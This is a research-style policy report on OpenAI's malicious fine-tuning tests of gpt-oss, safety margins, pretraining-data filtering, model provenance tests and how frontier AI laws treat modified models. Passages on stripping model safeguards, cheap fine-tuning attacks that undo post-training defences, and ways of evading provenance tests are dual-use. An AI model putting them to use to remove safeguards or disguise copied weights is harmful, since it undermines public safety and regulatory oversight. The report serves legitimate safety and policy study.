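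Fine-tuning did even less for hacking. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a flaw to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges held out of training, the model remained 3 points behind o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The model failed mostly because of weak general agent skills. It wasted time on slow commands, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in these skills, so a few hundred hacking exercises added little.

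Wallace and colleagues also asked how far repeated attempts could take the hacking model. They fitted this curve to its pass@k scores:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of one attempt. If α = 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means that the model tends to fail repeatedly on the same challenges. With an illustrative p of 20 per cent, independent attempts would reach 75 per cent success after six or seven tries, but with α = 0.31 it would take about 367. OpenAI's fitted curve also reached 75 per cent at 367 attempts. That is probably a long extrapolation, because the company's standard hacking test used only 16 attempts per challenge. Hundreds of failures would be a serious problem for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network, but not for someone searching a copy of a program for flaws.

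### The decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field even after this fine-tuning. The company also compared gpt-oss with models people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek's R1 update, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI had not fine-tuned those three for biology, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss would add. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

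Outside reviewers made 22 recommendations on the method, and OpenAI acted on 11. The evaluation group METR (2025), which made 17 of them, found that OpenAI had fully adopted five of METR's six most urgent recommendations, including one to add more training data on faulty protocols. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

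The most serious weakness in the published case for release is that outsiders can check that gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 or below it, but not how far either model was from the High threshold. METR describes o3 as close to that threshold. o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, so the verdict on gpt-oss depended heavily on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had also just treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

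### What the test left out

METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe an imagined attacker by six attributes, including how much time the attacker has. OpenAI specified the attacker's skill, equipment and budget but not the time available, although a state could work on the weights for years.

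The study also assumed that the attacker would only continue post-training. This excluded continued pretraining, the method most likely to improve gpt-oss's main weakness, factual knowledge. The model scored 95.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME but only 16.8 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where OpenAI's o4-mini scored 23.4 per cent. RL on a few sets of biology questions probably could not have filled this gap, although a browser fills part of it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more pretraining might have produced further gains, and that their training dataset was small and their tools simple.

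METR points out that OpenAI also excluded the case in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publishes the result. An attacker could then begin from that better model. Companies do build on one another's weights in this way, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

The teacher models also dated from mid-2025. OpenAI used o3 to create some of the biology examples, and a precursor of o3 to write hacking solutions for supervised fine-tuning, which did not help. By April 2026 there were far better models, whose outputs nobody could have used to train gpt-oss in 2025. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every expert score on its tests of biological knowledge.

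Someone else might therefore reach High later, even though OpenAI's engineers failed to in 2025. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Similar studies since

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and found such a test only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them. A voluntary White House programme reviews some closed frontier models for hacking risks but reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.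 On safety, it didn’t*.

The closest comparable study, *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, covers older models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights and measured their dangerous knowledge and skills before and after. The difference was greater in larger models. A larger model has more knowledge that its refusals keep from users, so tests on a small model would underestimate the effect of removing safeguards from the largest model in the same family.

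OpenAI's comparison with other open models has also become less reassuring. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little to what was already available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites hacking tests from July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap between leading open and closed models. As open models improve, a new one can compare well with the others because it adds little, even if all of them are dangerous.

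### Compute-equivalent gain and safety margins

A developer could allow for later improvements by setting its limit well below the level it considers dangerous. How far below depends on how much further training might add. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements in December 2023, because fine-tuning, better prompts and new tools raise scores on different tests and are hard to compare. Their compute-equivalent gain is the increase in the original training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount:

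compute-equivalent gain = C₁ / C₀

C₀ is the compute used to train the model, and C₁ is the compute that an ordinary model would need to match the improved one. Suppose that a model scores 40 per cent, each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points, and fine-tuning raises the score to 47. An ordinary model would need 10^0.7, or about 5, times as much compute to reach that score, so the gain, C₁/C₀, is about 5. Some of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains of more than 20.

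One limit of the unit is that Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from published results and ran no experiments of their own. The gain also varies widely between tests, as it did in Epoch AI's estimates for the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. It cannot be calculated for the simulated network attacks, where every model scored zero without hints.

Companies used similar reasoning to decide when to test a model again. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, that December, required tests after every twofold increase. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three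 months of progress in fine-tuning. Later that year, Anthropic lengthened its three-month interval to six months.

The safety margin has to cover all the gains that could occur between one test and the next. If a company tests after every fourfold increase and expects fine-tuning to be equivalent to another fivefold increase, it needs a twentyfold margin, assuming the two gains multiply. In the example above, the company would have to act 13 points below the dangerous score.

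Such rules work only for models that the company still controls. Zhang notes that nearly all published frameworks set thresholds for hacking and for biological and similar weapons. But each framework binds only the company that wrote it. Moonshot could not retest Kimi K2.5 at each stage of Cursor's work. After an open release, the margin would have to cover every later improvement by anyone, and a fivefold allowance would be too small. By Cursor's count, the total compute for Composer 2.5 was 6.7 times that of its base model, before counting any gains from better methods.

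OpenAI did not publish a margin of this kind. It measured the effect of fine-tuning directly, which is better than assuming a multiple from a survey, but it did not visibly allow for later improvements in methods. Any allowance was probably small, because gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 in biology and o3 was close to the High threshold.

### Making weights hard to retrain

Some researchers try to make the weights resist dangerous training. OpenAI made a modest attempt with gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous material before pretraining and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. The halving had little visible effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little from further pretraining on biology. This inference is not very secure, because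 half of a large collection may contain most of the same facts, whereas the filtered documents may contain facts missing from the model's training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a more thorough version of the idea by removing text related to biological threats before pretraining. Casper and colleagues, five of whom also worked on that study, report that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the model's training compute. The filter also discarded many harmless documents.

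The filtered models withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject. Defences added after pretraining have done much worse. Their developers often report resistance to thousands of examples, but even the best lasted only a few hundred steps when other researchers attacked the models. This is probably because these defences suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, so a little training can restore it, whereas a model that never learned the material has to learn it from the attacker's data.

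Thousands of training steps are still not much of an obstacle to a well-equipped attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that such an attack might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable data may be harder than paying for the chips, but they are unsure how much that would hinder an attacker.

The filtered models could also still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper that contained the answer. One of the methods for suppressing knowledge after pretraining protected against this, but fine-tuning removed the protection. This gap is serious because much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology version of gpt-oss came from using a web browser. Human experts search more effectively than novices, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge might also use a browser less effectively. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of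 this in large models.

Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science from the training data. It has done little against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, or in some narrower scientific topics. Hacking knowledge is especially difficult to filter because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Larger models may also need stricter filtering if they learn more from each document the filter misses. Developers can also teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, but so far the false beliefs do not carry over reliably to new questions.

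Filtering pretraining data would do little to reassure one state about a developer in another, because the developer can keep the documents it removes and later train the same checkpoint on them.

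## Tests that show which model another came from

Enforcing a rule that covers a model's descendants requires a way to recognise them. A label in the program's traffic revealed the base model of Composer 2, but a developer who wanted to hide a model's origin would remove such labels. Provenance tests use evidence from the models themselves. They start from a null hypothesis, usually that two models are unrelated, and calculate a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Some tests compare weights, so the tester needs both models' files. Others compare outputs and require only the ability to query both models.

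### Comparing weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small components that each compute one number. Their order is arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change what the model does. If two models are trained from separate random starting weights, there is no particular reason for unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. But unit 17 in a fine-tuned copy still resembles unit 17 in the original, because fine-tuning changes each weight only a little.

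Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this fact. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. In the simplest version, they measure how similar the two sets of weights are, then shuffle one model's hidden units T times and measure again after each shuffle:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

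If the original order matches better than all of 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. Getting a much lower p-value would take many more shuffles. A faster version pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and calculates the rank correlation between their positions. The pairing is random for unrelated models, while in a copy almost every unit pairs with its counterpart.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight Llama design, and identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and its derivatives, the p-values were too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One derivative, Llemma, had received 750 billion further tokens of training, more than a third of what Meta used for Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2. To check for false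 alarms, they trained two models on the same data with different starting weights, and the test did not link them.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the models' embeddings, the lists of n numbers that represent each token. They calculate the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's, then the reordering of the n positions that comes closest to that rotation. A score c measures the fit and equals n when it is perfect. The p-value is roughly

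p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

where n! corrects for choosing the best of all possible reorderings. In one experiment they took a small Qwen model with n = 896, gave it a different tokenizer and blank embeddings, and trained it further. After 12 billion tokens, c was 325.9. The natural logarithm of 896! is about 5,199 and c²/2 is about 53,105, so p ≈ e^(−47,906), or about 10^(−20,806). After only 1.6 billion tokens, c had been 94.5, which gives a c²/2 of 4,465. That is less than 5,199, so the embeddings did not yet show any relationship, although the rest of the model still came from Qwen.

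A p-value as small as 10^(−20,806) rules out chance, but it doesn't show that one model came from the other, because both of these tests also count two models as related if they share random starting weights.

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, use more evidence. If θ_P is the claimed parent's weights, θ_C the child's and θ_0 the random weights from which the parent's training started, they build a third model with weights

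θ_Δ = θ_0 + θ_P − θ_C.

The third model is meant to hold the knowledge that fine-tuning changed or removed. The researchers give all three models the same probe questions and convert the responses into vectors. If the child really came from the parent, its vector plus the third model's should roughly equal the parent's. They describe this as a necessary condition, so meeting it does not prove descent. They also want to reject false claims, such as when someone steals a model's grandparent and presents it as the parent.

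The method assumes that a trusted authority can obtain the suspect's weights through the courts and that the claimant can supply θ_0 and the probe questions. A state with a leaked checkpoint would seldom have the random weights the checkpoint was trained from, and no court could order the rival state to hand over its new model.

### Comparing outputs

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only querying the models. The tester gives the suspected child, the candidate parent and a set of control models the same unfinished sentences and records the next token each model chooses. The test statistic, μ, is the share of prompts on which the child and parent choose the same token. For each control model i, the null hypothesis is that μ is no higher than μ_i, the child's agreement with that control. The tester concludes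 that the child descends from the parent only if the test rejects this hypothesis for every control.

To compare two such shares over T prompts, the researchers use a z-test:

z = (μ − μ_i) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

where m is the average of μ and μ_i. Suppose that the child agrees with the candidate parent on 45 per cent of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40 per cent. Then z is about 3.9, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance is about 1 in 20,000. With only 100 prompts, z would be 0.7, which is no evidence at all.

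The researchers tested the method on over 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Its precision, the share of reported relationships that were real, was 90 to 95 per cent. Its recall, the share of real relationships that it reported, was 80 to 90 per cent.

More prompts raised recall but lowered precision. With enough prompts, a tiny difference in agreement becomes statistically significant, though it often has causes other than descent, such as similar training data. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55 per cent in a group of general-purpose models and below 10 per cent in a more varied group. If the candidate parent is a programming model and none of the controls are, any other programming model will look like its child.

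*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure for testing several candidates. It repeatedly picks out a candidate that is significantly more similar to the target than expected, until no such candidate remains. The resulting set is meant to include every true relative of the target at a chosen confidence level, which may be more useful to an investigator than a single name.

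### When true descendants are rare

The precision figures come from collections in which most models were derivatives. All 100 tested models in one of Nikolić's two collections were derivatives, as were 383 of the 531 (72 per cent) in the other. A far smaller share of all the new models on the market would be descendants of any particular checkpoint.

Suppose, for illustration, that a test catches 80 per cent of true descendants and wrongly flags 10 per cent of unrelated models. In a collection where 72 per cent of the models are derivatives, its precision would be 95 per cent, in line with the published results. The table shows the results for 1,000 models as descendants become rarer.

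| Share that are true descendants | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 576 | 28 | 95% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

When one model in 100 is a descendant, more than nine in ten of the same test's positive results are false. For 95 per cent of them to be correct again, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 2,350.

Identifying a model's parent is easier when the investigator already suspects a particular one. Nikolić and colleagues report precision close to 100 per cent in that setting, but half of the pairs they tested were a real parent and its derivative, and they chose the false parents at random. In a real dispute, the suspected parent is usually a model that already looks similar, which makes a false alarm more likely.

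### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning that it had used the smaller model's weights to start a larger one and then trained the larger model further.

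Attention in each layer uses four weight matrices. For each matrix, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights vary, and traced how it changed from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the four resulting curves and correlated them with the same curves from other models. Pangu's correlations with Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

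Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that it had trained the model entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

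The accusers also pointed to copyright notices in Huawei's published code that named the Qwen team, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Huawei replied that it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The notices are good evidence that Huawei reused code, which is common and often permitted, but they reveal little about where the weights came from.

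The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The test reduces billions of weights to four short curves with one point per layer, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly without a common cause. Yoon and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and their main comparison covers 12 models (66 pairs), too few to show how often unrelated models would score above 0.9. Correlations within the Qwen family range from 0.4 to 0.9, so the score may partly reflect similar training methods. If it does, a developer who imitated Alibaba's methods could get a high score without copying any weights.

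Some evidence also supports the test, which Zhang and Goldstein report was 99.6 per cent accurate on LeaFBench, a public benchmark of related and unrelated models. It caught 99.2 per cent of related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. But they note that LeaFBench lacks some kinds of derivative, including upscaled models, so it is a poor guide to a case about turning a small model into a larger one. Yoon and colleagues show that a Qwen model documented as upcycled kept much of its parent's pattern, but that is a single example.

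Zhang and Goldstein, whose test is more rigorous, list Pangu among models of unclear origin. The published evidence justified further investigation, but not Yoon and colleagues' accusations of plagiarism and fabrication. Both models' weights are public, so a test that matches individual hidden units would be a much better basis for judgment.

Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, almost as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. So even if Pangu started from another model's weights, as its accusers claim, Huawei may have done most of the training itself. A provenance test cannot measure how much of a model's ability came from its parent.

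### What weakens the tests

Weight tests can still identify a model's origin after long further training. Zhang and Goldstein correctly linked DeepSeek-V3.1 to its predecessor despite 840 billion tokens of extra pretraining. Outputs change much faster than weights. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from it in next-token predictions than two independently trained models did.

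A copier can shuffle a model's hidden units without changing its outputs. This defeats the exact version of Zhu's test, because unit 17 in the copy may now correspond to unit 4,302 in the original. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that uses two matrices in each layer. A copier has to shuffle both matrices the same way or the model stops working. The tester matches the two models' units once with each matrix and checks whether the two matchings agree. This version lacks an exact mathematical guarantee, but it gave the right answer for all 210 pairs and still worked after the researchers retrained individual blocks of a model from scratch.

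Simpler comparisons are less reliable. *FNF* (2026) describes how reordering and rescaling weights can defeat direct comparison, and reports that one common similarity measure gave high scores to clearly unrelated models. Adding random noise is less useful to someone hiding a copy, because in Zhang and Goldstein's experiments it ruined the model long before it hid the relationship. They acknowledge that some combinations of changes might still evade their method.

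Developers can also combine parts of several models, so Zhu and colleagues tested each component separately. They found that StripedHyena, a model with a different architecture, shares some parts with a Mistral model. They also identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. If a developer averages the weights of two models, a test might link the result to both, but it would not show how much each contributed. These tests also cannot establish which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

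Cisco has released a free tool that combines five comparisons of two models' weights into a score. It misclassified 4 of 111 pairs, all involving drastic changes: either distillation that cut a model from 12 layers to 4 and halved their width, or further training with a completely rebuilt vocabulary. Cisco leaves tokenizers out of the score because many unrelated models share one.

The most serious gap in weight tests is that they cannot detect distillation. If a student starts from its own random weights, it shares no weights with its teacher, so even a perfect test would correctly show the two as independent. If the student starts from a third company's model, the test will trace it to that model. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models would show up as descendants of Qwen, with no sign of R1.

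Tests of a model's outputs might detect a teacher's influence. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of Qwen in NVIDIA's Nemotron models in *Models don’t have passports*. Some of these models start from Qwen weights, some from Llama and some from NVIDIA's own. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in two catalogues, one based on weights and the other on behaviour, and counted how many were Qwen models.

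| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of nearest models, by weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

The models built on NVIDIA's own weights are no closer to Qwen in their weights than chance would predict, but they are somewhat closer in behaviour. This could be because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data. Chang and colleagues caution that differences between the catalogues, or chance, could also explain it. Zhang and Goldstein note that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions, so similar behaviour does not establish shared weights.

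### Whether a student counts as a descendant

Researchers disagree about what descent means. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their random starting weights were independent, even if one model was trained entirely on the other's outputs. Zhang and Goldstein likewise look only for a relationship between weights. Under either definition, Alpaca descends from LLaMA but not from the OpenAI model that generated its training examples.

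Cisco's definition is wider. As Chang and colleagues describe it, two models are linked if one derives from the other's checkpoint, through a mechanical change such as pruning, through formal distillation, or through any chain of these steps. Training on synthetic data from another model does not count by itself.

That distinction is hard to apply in practice. DeepSeek's six distilled models learned only from written solutions, which are also synthetic data. A developer who wanted to avoid a link under Cisco's definition could train on a teacher's text instead of its probabilities and still get much of the benefit.

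A definition that included all training on another model's outputs would close this loophole, but it would also cover many models, including V3-Base, whose pretraining data contains OpenAI answers. If any such text counts as a link, few recent models are unrelated, and no test has a clean control group. A definition based on weights leaves out much of what developers learn from one another, but an inspector with both sets of weights can usually check whether two models meet it.

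Chang and colleagues also distinguish a model's descent from the evidence for it. Cisco's standard requires official documentation, a check of the checkpoints or an authoritative outside analysis to establish a link between two models, and does not accept a similarity score alone.

### Old weights and query access to a new model

A state that holds a rival's old weights but can only query the rival's new model cannot run a weight test, but it can use the method of Nikolić and colleagues. It would run the old model and the controls on its own computers and send the same prompts to the new model. The researchers cut the number of prompts needed from 3,000 to about 500, without losing accuracy, by choosing those on which the known models disagree most. Using fewer prompts would help if the service limits or monitors queries.

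The state could also look for rare knowledge. Zhang and Goldstein write that questions about ancient Chinese oracle bone inscriptions helped expose Llama3-V as a copy of a MiniCPM model, because few other models could have read them. If the state has the old weights, it could search for similarly unusual answers from the old model and check whether the new model repeats them. Some developers plant a secret phrase and response in a model so they can later identify models derived from it. The state could trace its own stolen weights this way, but only if it had planted the phrase before the theft.

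A match would still be ambiguous. Suppose DeepSeek had offered V4 only as a service and a rival had compared it with a copy of V3. Because the two share training data, V4 might well agree with V3 more than with any other company's models. The test would then indicate descent, although DeepSeek trained V4 from scratch. A better control would be a model the same company pretrained separately on similar data, but the state may not have one.

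A failure to match would be even weaker evidence. The published recall of 80 to 90 per cent was measured on small models after ordinary fine-tuning, not after a year of continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the developer is not trying to evade the test, but a rival could do so by altering some of its model's answers or training it to phrase things differently. Many services also offer only chat models that reason before they answer, and these may not simply continue an unfinished sentence.

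A state with only query access could find grounds for suspicion and decide which models to ask about. It would also need the new model's weights, or a proof from a cooperative developer, to establish that the new model inherited the old one's weights.

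## When the law treats a modified model as a new one

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and the European Union impose duties based mostly on how much computing went into a model, so few legal duties follow from proof that one model inherited another's weights. The laws differ on whether the base model's computing counts and on who is responsible for the modified model.

### California's running total

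Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with laws in New York and Illinois that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 53 applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. As the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, later training counts towards that figure:

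original training + later fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications > 10^26

A company cannot stay below the compute threshold by moving compute from pretraining to post-training. If it pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the law applies.

How to apply the sum is less clear when two companies share the work. In the statutory text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. Suppose one company publishes weights trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a start-up adds 2 × 10^25. The new model is a frontier model because its total exceeds 10^26, but neither company has used that much computing itself. Read literally, the law would cover the model but neither company. One could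 also argue that the start-up's total includes the computing used to train the base model, because the counting rule is part of the threshold it has to meet. This reading fits the words less well, but it fits the apparent purpose of counting later training.

Developers already covered by the law also have to decide when a new checkpoint needs a new report. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which copies much of California's law, requires a transparency report before a company deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. But according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. Companies could therefore reach different answers about the same training run, depending on how cautious they are.

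An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have extended a developer's duties to any "covered model derivative", including versions modified by other people. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Under the final version, a fine-tuned model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it would have remained a derivative of the original. SB 1047 would have left a smaller gap than SB 53 does, but it would have required developers of open-weight models to guard against changes they could not see or stop.

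In January 2025, the US Commerce Department also used the 10^26 figure in an export rule that controlled the unpublished weights of models above that threshold. The department rescinded the rule in May, days before companies had to comply.

### The European one-third test

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, which is normally the company that developed it. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published guidelines that explain, among other things, when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. The Commission decided that this was "not necessary for every modification", in a passage quoted by PYMNTS. What matters is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose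 AI Models* (2025), the change is significant if

compute used for the modification / compute used for the original model > 1/3.

The one-third threshold in the guidelines is "indicative" and does not replace the broader standard, so a modification below it could still be a significant change, at least in principle.

The one-third test applies only to outsiders. When the original provider trains its own model further, the result is part of the same model's lifecycle and never a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). On this view, R1, V3.1 and V3.2 are all stages of DeepSeek-V3, despite the large rise in their software scores, while V4 is new because DeepSeek pretrained it from scratch. R1 and its successors aren't exempt from the law, since DeepSeek remains their provider. An outsider who modifies a model using more than a third of its original training compute also takes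 on duties, but only for the modification.

### Composer and R1 under both tests

The table shows the results of the two numerical tests for three models, using the earlier estimates for Cursor's and DeepSeek's training. The lower figures for Composer apply if Cursor counted chip-hours, and the higher ones if it counted FLOP.

| Model | Total compute (10^24 FLOP) | Above California's 10^26? | Added compute, as a multiple of the base's | Above the EU's one third? |
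|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.3–3.5 | No | less than 0.06 | No |
| Composer 2 | 8.6–23 | No | 0.5–3 | Yes |
| Composer 2.5 | 11–38 | No | 0.9–5.7 | Yes |

The tests give different results for both Composer models because California's depends on whether a model is among the largest in the world, while the EU's depends on whether the modifier did a large share of the work. For R1 the last column is hypothetical, because DeepSeek modified its own model. If another company had downloaded V3-Base and trained R1 from it, that company would have been far below the one-third threshold.

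These results are fairly robust. For Composer 2.5 to reach 10^26, Moonshot would have had to use about 2.6 times as much computing on the base as the highest estimate assumes. The European ratio doesn't depend on Moonshot's token count, because Cursor published its own share, but it does depend on what Cursor counted. The low estimate for Composer 2 assumes that an hour of Cursor's training did a sixth as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining. If it did less than a ninth as much, the ratio for Composer 2 would fall below one third.

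The guidelines measure compute in FLOP, and their annex gives one method for estimating it from the hardware and another from the model's architecture. A hardware estimate must account for how heavily the chips were used, so Cursor could not simply report its share of chip-hours.

The EU's AI Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and this brings heavier duties. Kimi K2.5 is below that threshold on the estimate used here. If the base model's compute counts towards the derivative's total, Composer 2 is above the threshold on one reading of Cursor's figures and below it on the other. Composer 2.5 is above it on both readings, but on the lower one it would fall below if Moonshot had used fewer than about 27 trillion tokens instead of the assumed 30 trillion. A published token count would resolve most of this uncertainty.

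All of this assumes that Composer is still a general-purpose model. Both laws exclude models that lack generality, and Cursor specialised Composer entirely in coding. A model that can write and run almost any program probably still qualifies, but a narrower derivative might not, so specialised training could take a model outside a law that covered its base, even if the speciality were dangerous.

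### New York's clause on distilled models

The original RAISE Act was unusual in covering distilled models as well as models trained with a great deal of computing. According to JD Supra, it defined a frontier model as one either trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or produced by distilling such a model at a cost above $5 million. Distillation meant using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. This included training on a model's written answers, which is how most outsiders distill closed models.

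An amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed both the distillation clause and the $100 million condition, leaving a definition like California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

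The clause might not have achieved much. It would not have covered DeepSeek's six distilled models, because their teacher model was trained with only a few per cent of 10^26 operations. A Chinese model trained on Claude's answers might have qualified, but a regulator would have had to show that it was smaller than Claude, whose size Anthropic does not publish. The regulator would also have needed evidence of the distillation, which comparing the models' weights cannot provide.

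Another difficulty was whether the $5 million floor applied to everything spent on training the student or only to the distillation. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's reported training of V3 cost about $5.6 million, while all the work on R1-Zero and R1 cost $294,000. A model like V3 would barely have exceeded the floor if all training spending counted, but hardly any known student would have if only distillation did.

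Even without these problems, the law would not apply to a foreign government that trained stolen weights, because the amendment's definition of a "person" includes companies and other nongovernmental bodies but not states.

### Small steps and unknown bases

A series of small modifications can add up to a large one. Suppose that three companies in turn each add 30 per cent to the computing behind the model they receive. The final model has had

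1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

times as much computing as the first, yet no company has added more than a third to the model it received. If a regulator measured each addition against the first model in the chain, the second and third companies would pass the European mark, with 39 and 51 per cent. But companies that each added 30 per cent of the first model's computing would still stay below it, however long the chain became. A regulator could look at the combined change in capabilities instead, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but it would then have to decide which company was responsible.

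A single company could also divide its work into small steps. For example, no single day of Cursor's updates to Composer would use close to a third of the computing used to train Kimi. Treating each release as a separate modification would make little sense, though, and the Commission would presumably add them together. The case for counting each step separately is stronger when unrelated companies carry out the steps.

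California's running total was meant for this sort of case, but it may also leave out some training. The wording that New York copied counts the original run and the modifications that "the developer applies" to an earlier model. If three companies worked on a model in turn, the last might argue that the middle company's training belongs to neither category. Leaving that training out of the total would be odd, but a company close to the threshold would have a reason to try the argument.

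Both approaches require a figure for the base model's training compute. Moonshot has not published enough to calculate Kimi's exactly, and many developers disclose less. According to Freshfields, the EU lets a modifier who neither knows the original compute nor can estimate it use a fallback threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

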